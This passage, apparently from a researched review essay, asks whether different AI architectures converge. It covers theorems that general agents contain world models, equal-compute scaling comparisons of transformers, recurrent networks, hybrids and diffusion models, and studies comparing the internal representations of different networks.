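Several papers from 2026 relax the theorem's conditions, and some also expose its weak points. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as their failure rate is under one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that, for agents that do not randomise, much simpler goals are enough, each offering a choice between just two sequences.

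Oddly, as Cifuentes himself points out, the extension to partial observation holds even if every state looks identical to the agent, because the goals refer to the true, hidden states and set no deadline. Once the agent has placed its bet, it can wander at random and do as well as any agent could. The only skill it needs is betting well, which requires knowing the odds, so it is not very surprising that its choices reveal them. These bets are a long way from what people usually mean by acting intelligently in the world, although a defender can correctly answer that an agent competent at all goals up to some depth must be competent at these too. Cifuentes adds that a time penalty might make the result false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may not need to know the true probabilities at all.

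Agents with partial information need memory, and two papers examine what that memory must contain. Suppose two buildings have an identical corridor junction, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other. An agent that isn't told which building it is in can leave both reliably only if its memory at the junction differs between them. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves this more generally for environments that require different actions in the same state. The result covers only differences that affect what the agent should do, and it doesn't specify how the memory encodes them.

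Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, comes closest to proving that different designs would not produce different kinds of general intelligence. Nayebi requires agents to be competent on average rather than on every goal, allows random choices and partial observation, and tests agents with bets on what they will observe after a given series of actions. An agent that does well must distinguish between any two histories that call for opposite confident bets. Nayebi proves that if two agents both do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither agent's memory makes distinctions the tests don't require, their memories match exactly up to relabelling. This means that whenever one agent treats two histories as the same, so does the other.

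Nayebi suggests on this basis that similar internal organisation should emerge across architectures as AI systems become more capable, and links the result to the measured similarity of trained networks. However, this conclusion depends heavily on the theorem's assumptions. Real networks probably store a great deal that no particular test requires, and the theorem does not show that this extra content would be similar across networks. Systems built in different ways also tend to face different tests. A model trained on text and a robot trained by reward have to distinguish different things, and Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. Two systems with matching memories could also still use different algorithms, since relabelling can turn a convenient format into an awkward one.

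He also points out that even a perfect world model's transition probabilities do not determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Suppose that half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. Two agents could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether a particular patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. Both figures are consistent with a useless drug and with one that cures half the patients and harms the other half.

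The most serious criticism concerns the requirement that one failure rate hold for every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu et al., 2026) proves that an imperfect agent that acts only on the current state and its goal cannot keep to any fixed failure rate below 100% as goals get deeper, because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 1% worse than the best agent at a sub-goal, and must achieve it 69 times in a row, succeeds about half as often. On this view, no real system is competent at every goal, so a guarantee that assumes such competence does not apply to any real system.

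Richens and colleagues had partly anticipated the problem. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, their trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth they tested, yet the average error of the recovered model still fell as the agents got better at deep goals. Lu and colleagues go further by replacing the global guarantee with a local one. They identify individual transitions that an agent handles well and prove that the agent's implied model is accurate there, though identifying these transitions requires a reliable estimate of the true probabilities. For other transitions, they show that an observer can always construct a false model of the world that makes poor behaviour look competent, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal what the agent has learned.

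A maze of 625 cells illustrates this. The agent fetched a key and opened a door by a nearly optimal route when they were placed at transitions that had passed the test. The same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at transitions that had failed it. This version of the theorem is more realistic than the original, but it gives less support to the idea that all general agents must be alike. Two agents' models have to agree only about the parts of the world that both agents handle well. If one design handles only the key and door well and another handles only the pen and paper well, their models need not agree about either.

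## Experiments that swap the architecture at equal compute

Proofs about what a network can represent don't establish how much training it needs to learn it. Researchers measure this by training two designs on the same text with the same amount of compute and comparing their errors. The results are mostly evidence about the reachability claim, but also about the distinctness claim when researchers test separate skills.

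### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

The error in question is the loss: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text outside its training data. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.3, and one that always gives it an even chance has a loss of 0.69. Loss falls smoothly as models grow. The usual scaling law, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, is

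L(N, D) = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers find A, B, p and q by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every word of a text. When a developer divides a compute budget C between parameters and data in the best proportion, the formula simplifies, and the loss above the floor is a·C^(−α).

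The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new design reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss. If the old design needs compute C and the new one needs C/8, the gain is 8. Earlier studies mostly gave one number for each invention. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) instead treats the gain as a function of compute, because it may change with scale.

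Suppose that one design's error above the floor is a·C^(−α) and a rival's is b·C^(−β), with the same floor and with β at least as large as α. When the slower-improving design spends C, the rival matches its error with a budget C′ for which b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α). Solving for C′ gives (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β), so the compute ratio is

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1 − α/β)

If α equals β, C drops out and the ratio stays at (a/b)^(1/α). The less efficient design can then reach any error its rival reaches by using a fixed multiple of the rival's compute, which supports the reachability claim. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a design that needs three times the compute would lag by about nine months.

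If β exceeds α, the ratio grows without limit. In principle, the slower-improving design can still reach any error above the floor with a finite amount of compute. But that amount may be more than anybody could supply, in which case the design fails the practical test of "enough compute".

Designs could also have different floors. If one design's loss falls below another's floor, no amount of compute lets the second design catch up, and the ratio is undefined. If general intelligence requires a loss below that floor, the second design cannot reach it by adding compute, though nobody knows what loss, if any, general intelligence corresponds to. Most studies rule this case out in advance by assuming that the floor depends only on the text and is therefore the same for every model. Gundlach and colleagues used a floor of 1.9 for every design, after fitting each design separately and getting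 values close to 1.9.

### An old recurrent network and a new one

Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from 1997 that dominated language modelling before the transformer. Learned gates control what an LSTM's memory keeps and discards. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained both designs on the same web text and searched separately for each design's best learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training.

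The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to come within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to come within 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so this ratio should grow as C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, and nearly double with every tenfold increase in C. The LSTM needs about 100 times more compute to get from 3.4 to 2.5, so the ratio should rise by a factor of about 3.6, close to the measured factor of 3.7.

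Old and modern transformers, by contrast, had almost the same exponent. When the team undid four post-2017 improvements, including newer ways of encoding word positions and of normalising the numbers inside the network, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Those improvements saved a roughly constant share of compute, while the move from LSTMs to transformers saved a larger share as compute budgets grew. The team extrapolated that, at 2023 budgets, moving from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

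The study extrapolates far beyond the models it trained. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and the training sequences were only 128 tokens long. The team also combined its results to estimate that training efficiency improved by a factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023. If the true difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, that factor could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. Gundlach and colleagues add that the field spent years learning how to tune transformers at scale and that they found little equivalent work on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

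In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result. They trained 292 transformers and 380 xLSTMs, a modern descendant of the LSTM. The models had between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, and the compute budgets ran from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOPs. At every budget, the xLSTM had a lower loss than a dense transformer, which uses all its parameters on every token.

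The paper attributes the transformer's disadvantage to model size. When compute was divided optimally between model size and training data, models of similar size had similar loss, whichever design they used. An xLSTM uses less compute to combine information from different tokens, so the same compute budget allows a larger network. The transformer's disadvantage grows with the length of the text because attention compares all pairs of tokens. The training sequences in this experiment were 8,192 tokens long.

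Both results can be true, because the experiments tested different recurrent networks under different conditions. The 1997 LSTM has to process tokens one at a time, while the xLSTM in this study has a memory update that hardware can compute in parallel. The xLSTM study also used sequences 64 times as long as those in the MIT study, which were short enough that attention took little compute. The two studies' model sizes do not overlap. The old LSTM's poor exponent was most likely a defect of that network rather than of recurrence in general.

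Three of the five xLSTM researchers, including Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, belong to NXAI, an Austrian company with a commercial interest in the result because it develops xLSTM. The team trained its transformers with a recipe derived from the one for xLSTM, which may not have suited transformers equally well. But the best size for these transformers grew with compute as an independent study had found, which suggests that the baseline was sound. The team compared only loss and did not test what the models could do.

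### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

A team mainly from Meta, which has no stake in xLSTM, also found that a recurrent design could slightly outperform a transformer. In *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models*, Bae, Acun and colleagues (2026) trained several designs with about a billion parameters, using 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPs for each. Mamba reached a lower loss than the transformer (2.736 against 2.750), and hybrids that combine attention and Mamba did better than either. The best hybrid reached a loss of 2.709 and answered 54.9% of questions correctly on standard benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for the transformer and 53.5% for Mamba.

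In a related test on equal data, a network with only one attention layer and twelve Mamba layers had a lower loss than either pure design. But putting attention layers at the front gave worse results than not mixing the two types, perhaps because attention there spreads almost evenly over the text and disrupts the local processing that Mamba does well.

The largest controlled comparison of a hybrid with a transformer is *Olmo Hybrid*, from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the institute's 7-billion-parameter transformer, Olmo 3, with recurrent layers in three-quarters of its positions. These layers, called Gated DeltaNet, have a memory that works like a table of labelled entries. Before writing to an entry, the network looks up what is already there and adds only the correction. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many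 subjects, with 49% fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35% fewer.

To find out whether the saving would last, Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to models of up to about a billion parameters. The laws predicted the loss of the finished 7-billion-parameter hybrid to within 0.3%. The exponents of the hybrid and transformer were statistically indistinguishable, but the margins of error were wide, so this is weak evidence that they are equal. With both exponents set to 0.22, the data coefficient B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. The transformer therefore needs about 1.8 times as much data to reach the same data-related error, since (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8. In the team's full projection, a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at a billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion.

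Merrill and colleagues propose a mechanism that also addresses the question of floors. They assume that predicting text consists of many small tasks, a few common and most rare, and that a model masters them in order of frequency. If a task suits the architecture, a small part of the network can carry it out exactly. Otherwise, the network can only build a large lookup table of common cases, which takes more examples to fill. An architecture that suits more of the tasks therefore needs less data at every scale. The exponent, however, depends only on how fast the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text.

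On this account, the architecture changes the floor only if some tasks are never fully learned, however long training lasts. Merrill and colleagues found no clear sign of this, though they caution that their estimates of the floor are imprecise. The model may also explain why so many exponents are nearly equal, but it does not explain why the LSTM's is lower.

Recurrent designs with elaborate memories may outperform simpler ones mostly because they are better at combining information from neighbouring words. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) compared a transformer with three recurrent designs in 64 training runs, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and 1 to 2 trillion tokens. Without any additions, Gated DeltaNet, which has a more elaborate memory, beat a simpler recurrent network that only fades old memories and adds new ones by up to 1.1 points on an average of 13 benchmarks.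 Allen-Zhu then added small components that mix each token's values with those of the three tokens before it, increasing the number of parameters by less than 0.2%. The gap shrank to 0.3 points or less, and the two networks' losses nearly coincided in the last part of training, down to the small rises and dips.

### Diffusion models, with plenty of data and with little

Diffusion language models learn to fill in blanked-out words. Comparing them with standard (autoregressive) models mainly tests the training objective rather than the architecture.

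An influential 2025 study estimated that diffusion language models need 16 times as much training compute as autoregressive models to match them. In *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate. With a similar method, they got a ratio of 17.8. But that method scores a diffusion model as if it filled in blanks in random order, when in practice it starts with the blanks it is most confident about. Scoring the same models in the order they actually use lowered the ratio to 12.8.

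The rest of the reduction came from changing the models. Most large diffusion models now generate text in blocks, finishing one before starting the next. With blocks of 32 tokens and a network that processes finished and blanked text separately, the compute multiplier was 7.8. It fell to 4.6 with blocks of 8 tokens and 3.0 with blocks of 4. Part of this improvement comes from making the models more like autoregressive ones, since a model that generates blocks of one token is autoregressive.

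The fitted exponents were similar, at 0.0618 for the autoregressive model, 0.0659 for full diffusion and 0.0627 for diffusion with blocks of 4. (They are not comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, because Wang and colleagues fitted curves without a floor.) Over the range tested, diffusion therefore needs more compute than the autoregressive model by a nearly constant factor. The gap would narrow a little with scale if the curves continued, because the slope for diffusion is slightly steeper.

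These comparisons assume a fresh supply of text, but developers may run short of good text before they run short of compute. If they must reuse text many times, the ranking can reverse. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that autoregressive models led at the compute budget that is optimal under scaling laws for a fixed set of text, but diffusion models overtook them with further training. In one comparison on 100 million distinct tokens, repeating the data reduced loss by 67% for diffusion models and 48% for autoregressive models.

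Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same crossover at a larger scale. They trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion distinct tokens of Python code. Both had enough compute for about 150 passes through the data, and the diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one. Larger models reached the crossover sooner, and more or better data delayed it.

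One cause of diffusion's advantage is that an autoregressive model gets the same prediction problems on every pass through the data and starts to memorise the answers, while a diffusion model gets a new set of blanks to fill in each time. Researchers dispute whether this explains the whole advantage. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the autoregressive model's training helped but did not close the gap. They also credit diffusion's ability to predict words in any order and the extra compute it uses on each passage.

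*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of diffusion's advantage on limited data to randomly dropping tokens. In its experiments, autoregressive models matched or beat diffusion once they were trained with similar random dropping and a penalty on large parameter values. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also keeps the autoregressive model and borrows only diffusion's use of many randomly altered versions of each passage. If that is enough to match diffusion, the advantage comes from a training technique that either design can use, and limited data gives no lasting reason to prefer one of them.

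### Equal averages and unequal skills

Average loss over all tokens can hide a large difference on a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on recalling something exactly from far back in the text, and one design's loss on those tokens is 5 higher than another's. That adds only 0.005 to its average loss, about a third of the margin by which Mamba beat the transformer in Meta's study. Researchers therefore test particular skills separately.

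Copying is the simplest example of why the architectures differ. To repeat a random string of n bits, a network must hold all n bits in memory when the string ends. A recurrent network whose memory holds fewer than n bits will fail, however much it is trained. A transformer keeps an entry for every token, so its memory grows with the text. Merrill and colleagues cite earlier research in which recurrent networks struggled with copying and recall because of this memory limit.

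*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the point as a general bound: the output can receive no more information about earlier text than the memory can hold. In one of their small tests, a network with a memory of 64 numbers got 99.4% of exact retrievals wrong, and adding one attention layer cut the error to zero. They note that the two networks did not have equal budgets, because the attention layer adds the growing memory that the task requires.

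Limited memory size is not the only reason recurrent networks do worse at ordinary recall. Allen-Zhu gave models five plain statements of people's birth years and asked for the first person's year. When the statements appeared alone, every model scored at least 99%. When they were scattered through 2,000 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text, both transformers with 8 billion parameters scored above 97%, and the best recurrent network of that size scored 68.2%. With 4,000 tokens, about six pages, the better transformer scored 94.6% and the best recurrent network 50.2%.

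Standard benchmarks did not reveal this. In one pair of models with 8 billion parameters, the recurrent model averaged 67.9 on 13 benchmarks and the transformer averaged 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of background, the recurrent model recalled the birth year 68.2% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the transformer. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge stored in a model's parameters, and recurrent networks are good at storing it. In Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, they held about 40% more knowledge per parameter than transformers did.

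The recurrent networks' memories could easily hold five names and years, so Allen-Zhu thinks the networks had not learned to retain them while reading other text. A transformer does not have to learn this, because it discards nothing. Recurrent networks tended to improve between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, and Allen-Zhu acknowledges that much longer training or better data might close the gap on texts of a few thousand tokens.

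Results also depend on the recall test. In the popular needle-in-a-haystack test, researchers hide an odd sentence, such as one announcing a "special magic number", in a long text. Allen-Zhu's recurrent networks scored nearly perfectly with 500 tokens of background text, probably because the sentence stands out. Bae and colleagues hid a random number paired with a city name in texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Mamba often missed numbers that appeared far from the end. The transformer lost almost all its accuracy beyond 8,000 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Hybrids still did well up to about one and a half times that length.

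The weakness also appears in practical tasks. When Bae and colleagues fine-tuned their models, Mamba scored 13.1 on summarising long government reports, compared with 20.6 for the transformer, although it did slightly better at answering questions about short passages (55.6 to 54.7).

Transformers do worse than recurrent networks at state tracking, which means keeping track of values as they change. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to read snippets of code that repeatedly change some variables and then give the value of one of them. The transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the number of changes grew, while a recurrent network made of Gated DeltaNet layers stayed nearly perfect. When the task was to look up one entry in a list of 128 bits, the transformer was nearly perfect and the recurrent network got 68% right, where guessing would get 50%. A third task required the model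 to track several pointers through a series of swaps and then look up the bit that one of them pointed to. Only a hybrid model, which combined the two architectures, was nearly perfect on all three tasks.

The recurrent network's success depended on one detail of its update. If two stored numbers are swapped, their sum stays the same and their difference changes sign. The standard Gated DeltaNet can multiply a part of its memory only by factors between 0 and 1, which can shrink a difference but never reverse its sign. Merrill and colleagues widened the range to between −1 and 1. Without that change, the network's accuracy on 128 updates fell to 22%. Two recurrent networks with nearly the same update can therefore differ sharply in one skill, so "recurrent" and "transformer" are rather coarse labels for predicting which tasks a system will do poorly.

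These contrasts are the clearest support that equal-compute experiments offer for the distinctness claim. Transformers and recurrent networks with similar average scores have different strengths and weaknesses, and no amount of training lets a network with a fixed memory copy more than that memory can hold. But the contrasts come from pure designs that have to answer immediately. A transformer can track the cups by writing out its working, and a recurrent network could look things up in an external store. Hybrids combine both kinds of memory in one network.

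Chen and colleagues also conjecture that the economics of running large models will push the whole field toward designs with both kinds of memory. If they are right, successful architectures would stop differing in these particular abilities. They describe the industry's current movement toward hybrids as consistent with this conjecture but not proof of it. Their own results did not separate the designs cleanly. On a task that needed both kinds of memory, only the hybrid succeeded reliably, solving it in every training run, but one purely recurrent network also solved it.

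Two designs can also tie because both are too weak for the test to show a difference. Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's year without letting them write out intermediate steps. Nearly every model scored at chance, which was one third, and even the transformers with 8 billion parameters got only about half right. Each run of that size cost roughly $100,000, so few groups can afford to compare architectures at the scale where such a skill would appear.

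### How a forecast from 2020 turned out

In 2020, after GPT-3 appeared, someone on an online forum asked how likely it was that researchers would show within five years that many other architectures also improve substantially as they grow. One respondent predicted that other architectures, probably including recurrent networks, would scale in the same pattern as the transformer but perform worse in absolute terms. The respondent also said that the choice of task mattered more than the choice of architecture.

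By late 2025, the xLSTM study had tested a recurrent design at up to 7 billion parameters, and by 2026 companies had trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that, in models that match images with text, linear attention follows a scaling law similar to that of standard attention. Linear attention takes less compute because the amount it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the input.

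The reply's prediction held for most designs, though it was too pessimistic about performance. Diffusion models fit it best. They had nearly the same scaling exponent as autoregressive models but needed 3 to 13 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Hybrids and the xLSTM had lower loss than the transformers they were compared with, so they needed less compute to match them. The old LSTM did not fit the prediction, because its disadvantage grew with scale, at least among very small models.

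Controlled comparisons have only recently approached the scale of GPT-3, the model that prompted the question. Training the Olmo hybrid took roughly 2 × 10^23 FLOPs, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3, and the largest xLSTM runs used less than half as much compute as the Olmo hybrid. Nearly all of these models learned to predict human-written text, so the experiments do not test the reply's claim that the task matters more than the architecture.

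## Comparisons of what different networks learn inside

Two networks can have equal losses and still reach their predictions in different ways. Researchers check for this by giving both networks the same inputs and comparing their representations, the patterns of numbers that the inputs produce inside each network. The results are mainly relevant to the distinctness claim.

Most methods for comparing two networks treat each input's representation as a point in space and measure how similarly the networks arrange the same inputs. Comparing the networks unit by unit does not work because they may have different numbers of units, and the tenth unit of one need not correspond to the tenth unit of the other.

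### Two similarity scores

Suppose that two tiny networks each represent a word by a single number.

| Word | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | −9 | −9 |
| dog | −7 | −7 |
| car | −1 | 7 |
| truck | 1 | 9 |
| apple | 7 | −1 |
| pear | 9 | 1 |

Both networks place the words in three tight pairs, but A has the vehicles in the middle and B has the fruit there.

The mutual nearest neighbours score is the simpler of the two. It is the fraction of an input's k nearest other inputs that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the score is 1 because every word has the same nearest neighbour in both networks (dog for cat, truck for car).

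Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all pairs of inputs at once. It first subtracts each unit's average, so that every unit's values centre on zero, as they already do here. For every pair of words, including each word with itself, it then multiplies the two words' numbers together. (In a network with many units, it does this unit by unit and adds up the results.) The product for cat and dog is 63 in both networks. For car and truck it is −1 in A but 63 in B. Each network now has a table K of 36 products, and CKA measures how well the tables match:

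CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) · K_B(i, j) / √( Σ K_A(i, j)² · Σ K_B(i, j)² )

Here the top of the fraction is 17,956 and the bottom is 68,644, so CKA is 0.26.

The same two networks therefore match perfectly on one score and poorly on the other. CKA ignores rotation and uniform rescaling but depends on the relative distances between inputs. The neighbour score depends only on which inputs are closest to each other. This difference explains much of the recent dispute about whether networks converge.

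### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training objective or type of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that visible things are shadows of an ideal reality. They argued that a photograph and its caption are partial projections of the same world, so a good model of either has to recover the same underlying structure.

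López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, summarise the proposed causes. Neural networks have an inductive bias toward simple solutions, which grows stronger with scale. Training on more tasks also narrows the choice of representations, because each new task rules out some that were good enough for the earlier ones. The argument resembles Gwern's and has the same weakness, because the simplest solution may depend on the architecture.

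The original test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Researchers gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each pair of models, they scored every layer of one against every layer of the other and reported the highest score. The language models had learned from text alone, yet the better a model was at language, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

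### How size inflates the scores

More capable models are usually larger, and larger models can score higher for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two such reasons, one related to width (how many numbers make up a representation) and the other to depth (the number of layers).

The effect of width is easiest to see with random numbers. Suppose that two unrelated networks each represent n inputs by d random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. An input's product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d in both networks. The product of two different inputs averages zero, with a typical size of √d. In the CKA formula, the n products of inputs with themselves match by chance and contribute about n·d² to the top of the fraction, while the rest roughly cancel. The sum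 of squares for each network is about n·d² + n²·d. The expected score is therefore about

n·d² / (n·d² + n²·d) = d / (d + n)

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks of width 1,024 would have a CKA of about 0.5, and two of width 8,192 about 0.89. This happens because random points in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, and any two arrangements of equally spaced points look alike. Real representations are less random, so the inflation is smaller, but Gröger and colleagues proved that it also occurs when two networks have some true similarity. In their example, with a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows, however weak that similarity is.

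This barely affects comparisons of nearest neighbours. If two networks are unrelated, the expected overlap between their lists of k neighbours is k/(n − 1), where n is the number of inputs. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is about 1% at any width.

Depth inflates both scores because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960 possible pairs of layers, while two 10-layer models have 100, and the highest of 960 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 100. Width also inflates the scores, so both effects apply to a model that is wider and deeper.

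Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling one model's inputs while keeping the other's in order, so that each picture was matched with a random caption, and then recomputing the score. They repeated this hundreds of times to find what scores arise when the models' representations are unrelated. The threshold t is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and the calibrated score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or zero if the real score s is below t. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth, they applied each shuffle to all the layers at once and recorded the highest score across them.

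They then repeated the Platonic test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation also fell, from 0.89 to 0.39, for Procrustes, another distance-based measure, which rotates one arrangement to fit the other as closely as possible. For mutual nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The same contrast appeared when they compared language models with models trained on video, although small video models did not match any language model well.

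Although a correlation of 0.45 is above zero, most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement was due to size, while the agreement about neighbours was not. Gröger and colleagues propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which things are close to each other. This is a weaker claim, because identical arrangements guarantee identical neighbours but not the reverse, as the six words above show.

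The problem of width also affects comparisons between AI models and brains. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with brain scans, and several found that larger models matched the brain better. But when one study compared trained models with untrained ones of the same width, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

### Shared groupings and different distances

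Switching from CKA to nearest neighbours changes two things at once, because CKA is global and uses distances, while the neighbour score is local and does not use them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separated these two changes.

They needed a global score that ignores distances. For each network, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs into one tree, then calculated the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the six-word example, network A's tree links dog to car and truck to apple, while B's links dog to apple and pear to car. Both trees also contain the three links within the pairs, so they share three of their five links, for a score of 0.6.

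On the same 204 pairs of models, this score behaved much like the neighbour score. It remained above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. You and colleagues conclude that convergence is not merely local, which is probably too strong. The shortest tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half its links are local, and in the example the three shared links are exactly these. Some of the correlation between the two scores (0.968) therefore follows from how they are defined.

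Their result about distances is more convincing. They gave each shared link a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree about its length:

weight = exp( −|log a − log b| / τ )

Here a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks, after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 91% when τ is 1 and 39% when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. At τ = 0.01, both fell to about 6%. The tendency of larger models to agree more also faded as the test became stricter. This was not inevitable, because a stricter test must lower the scores but need not change which models score highest.

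These models increasingly group the same things together, but the distances between things are much less consistent from model to model. Those distances could affect what a network does next, because its later layers calculate with the actual numbers and can treat near and distant neighbours differently.

The 204 pairs combine 12 language models with 17 vision models. The models differ in their data, objective and type of input, but all 29 are transformers, so the pairs barely test the effect of architecture. Some of the vision models had also learned from captioned pictures, which gives them an indirect link to language.

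### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

A more direct test of architecture holds the data and objective fixed. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) compared Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, with a Mamba model with 130 million. Both had learned to predict the same text, split into the same tokens.

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it unsuitable for comparison, so the team trained sparse autoencoders. These small networks rewrite a layer's 768 numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a list of 24,576. A feature often responds to something recognisable, such as digits or a particular word ending. The team ran a million tokens through both models and, for each Pythia feature, looked for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

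The average best correlation was 0.74. Wang and colleagues measured two baselines for comparison. The average was 0.76 when they matched Pythia with a second Pythia trained from a different random start, and 0.81 when they trained a second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model. Randomness in the method alone therefore keeps the score well below 1. A new random start lowers it by a further 0.05, and a change of architecture lowers it by only another 0.02.

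Corresponding features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, and a feature in Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 10.

The result has some weaknesses. The search covered twice as many features in Mamba as in the second Pythia, because Mamba has twice as many layers, and a larger search tends to find better matches by chance. Wang and colleagues also matched the features in the opposite direction and reached the same conclusion. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens. Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so the models may still represent more abstract concepts differently. Both models are also tiny by current standards.

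Wang and colleagues then examined one mechanism in detail. If a text mentions "Ann Lee" and later "Ann" again, both models predict "Lee". In a transformer, one attention component records, at each token, which token came before it, so "Lee" is recorded as following "Ann". At the second "Ann", another component finds the token with that record and copies it. In Mamba, a short filter in layer 17 combines neighbouring tokens and stores the result in memory, and the model can retrieve it at the second "Ann". The filter stores the result one token late, when the word after "Lee" arrives, and the researchers could not explain why.

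They describe this as the same algorithm in both models. This is true at a coarse level, since both store a pair and retrieve the second member when the first appears again. But the procedure has tighter limits in Mamba than in a transformer, because Mamba has to fit every pair into a fixed-size memory.

### Two studies that give architecture more weight

Two papers from 2026 seem to contradict the Mamba result, but neither is strong enough to overturn it.

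*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compares four models. Three read text from left to right, and the fourth, FLAN-T5, processes a passage in both directions at once. On 24 pairs of related words, CKA in the middle layers was between 0.16 and 0.42 among the first three models, but at most 0.11 between any of them and FLAN-T5. The neighbour scores overlapped, ranging from 0.19 to 0.43 among the first three and from 0.10 to 0.40 between them and FLAN-T5.

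Cárdenas Piepereit also trained small networks to translate one model's representation of a question into another's. With 20 test questions, the translation was closest to the right question 45–50% of the time among the left-to-right models, but only 5% of the time for FLAN-T5, no better than guessing. Cárdenas Piepereit also inserted translated representations into a model while it was writing, which steered the output toward the right question in 7 of 30 trials for one pair of models and in none for the other two pairs.

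All four models are transformers, and FLAN-T5 differs from the others in both its training objective and the direction of its attention. Because it is the only such model, nobody can tell which difference matters, or whether the cause is something else specific to FLAN-T5. The sample of 20 questions is also very small.

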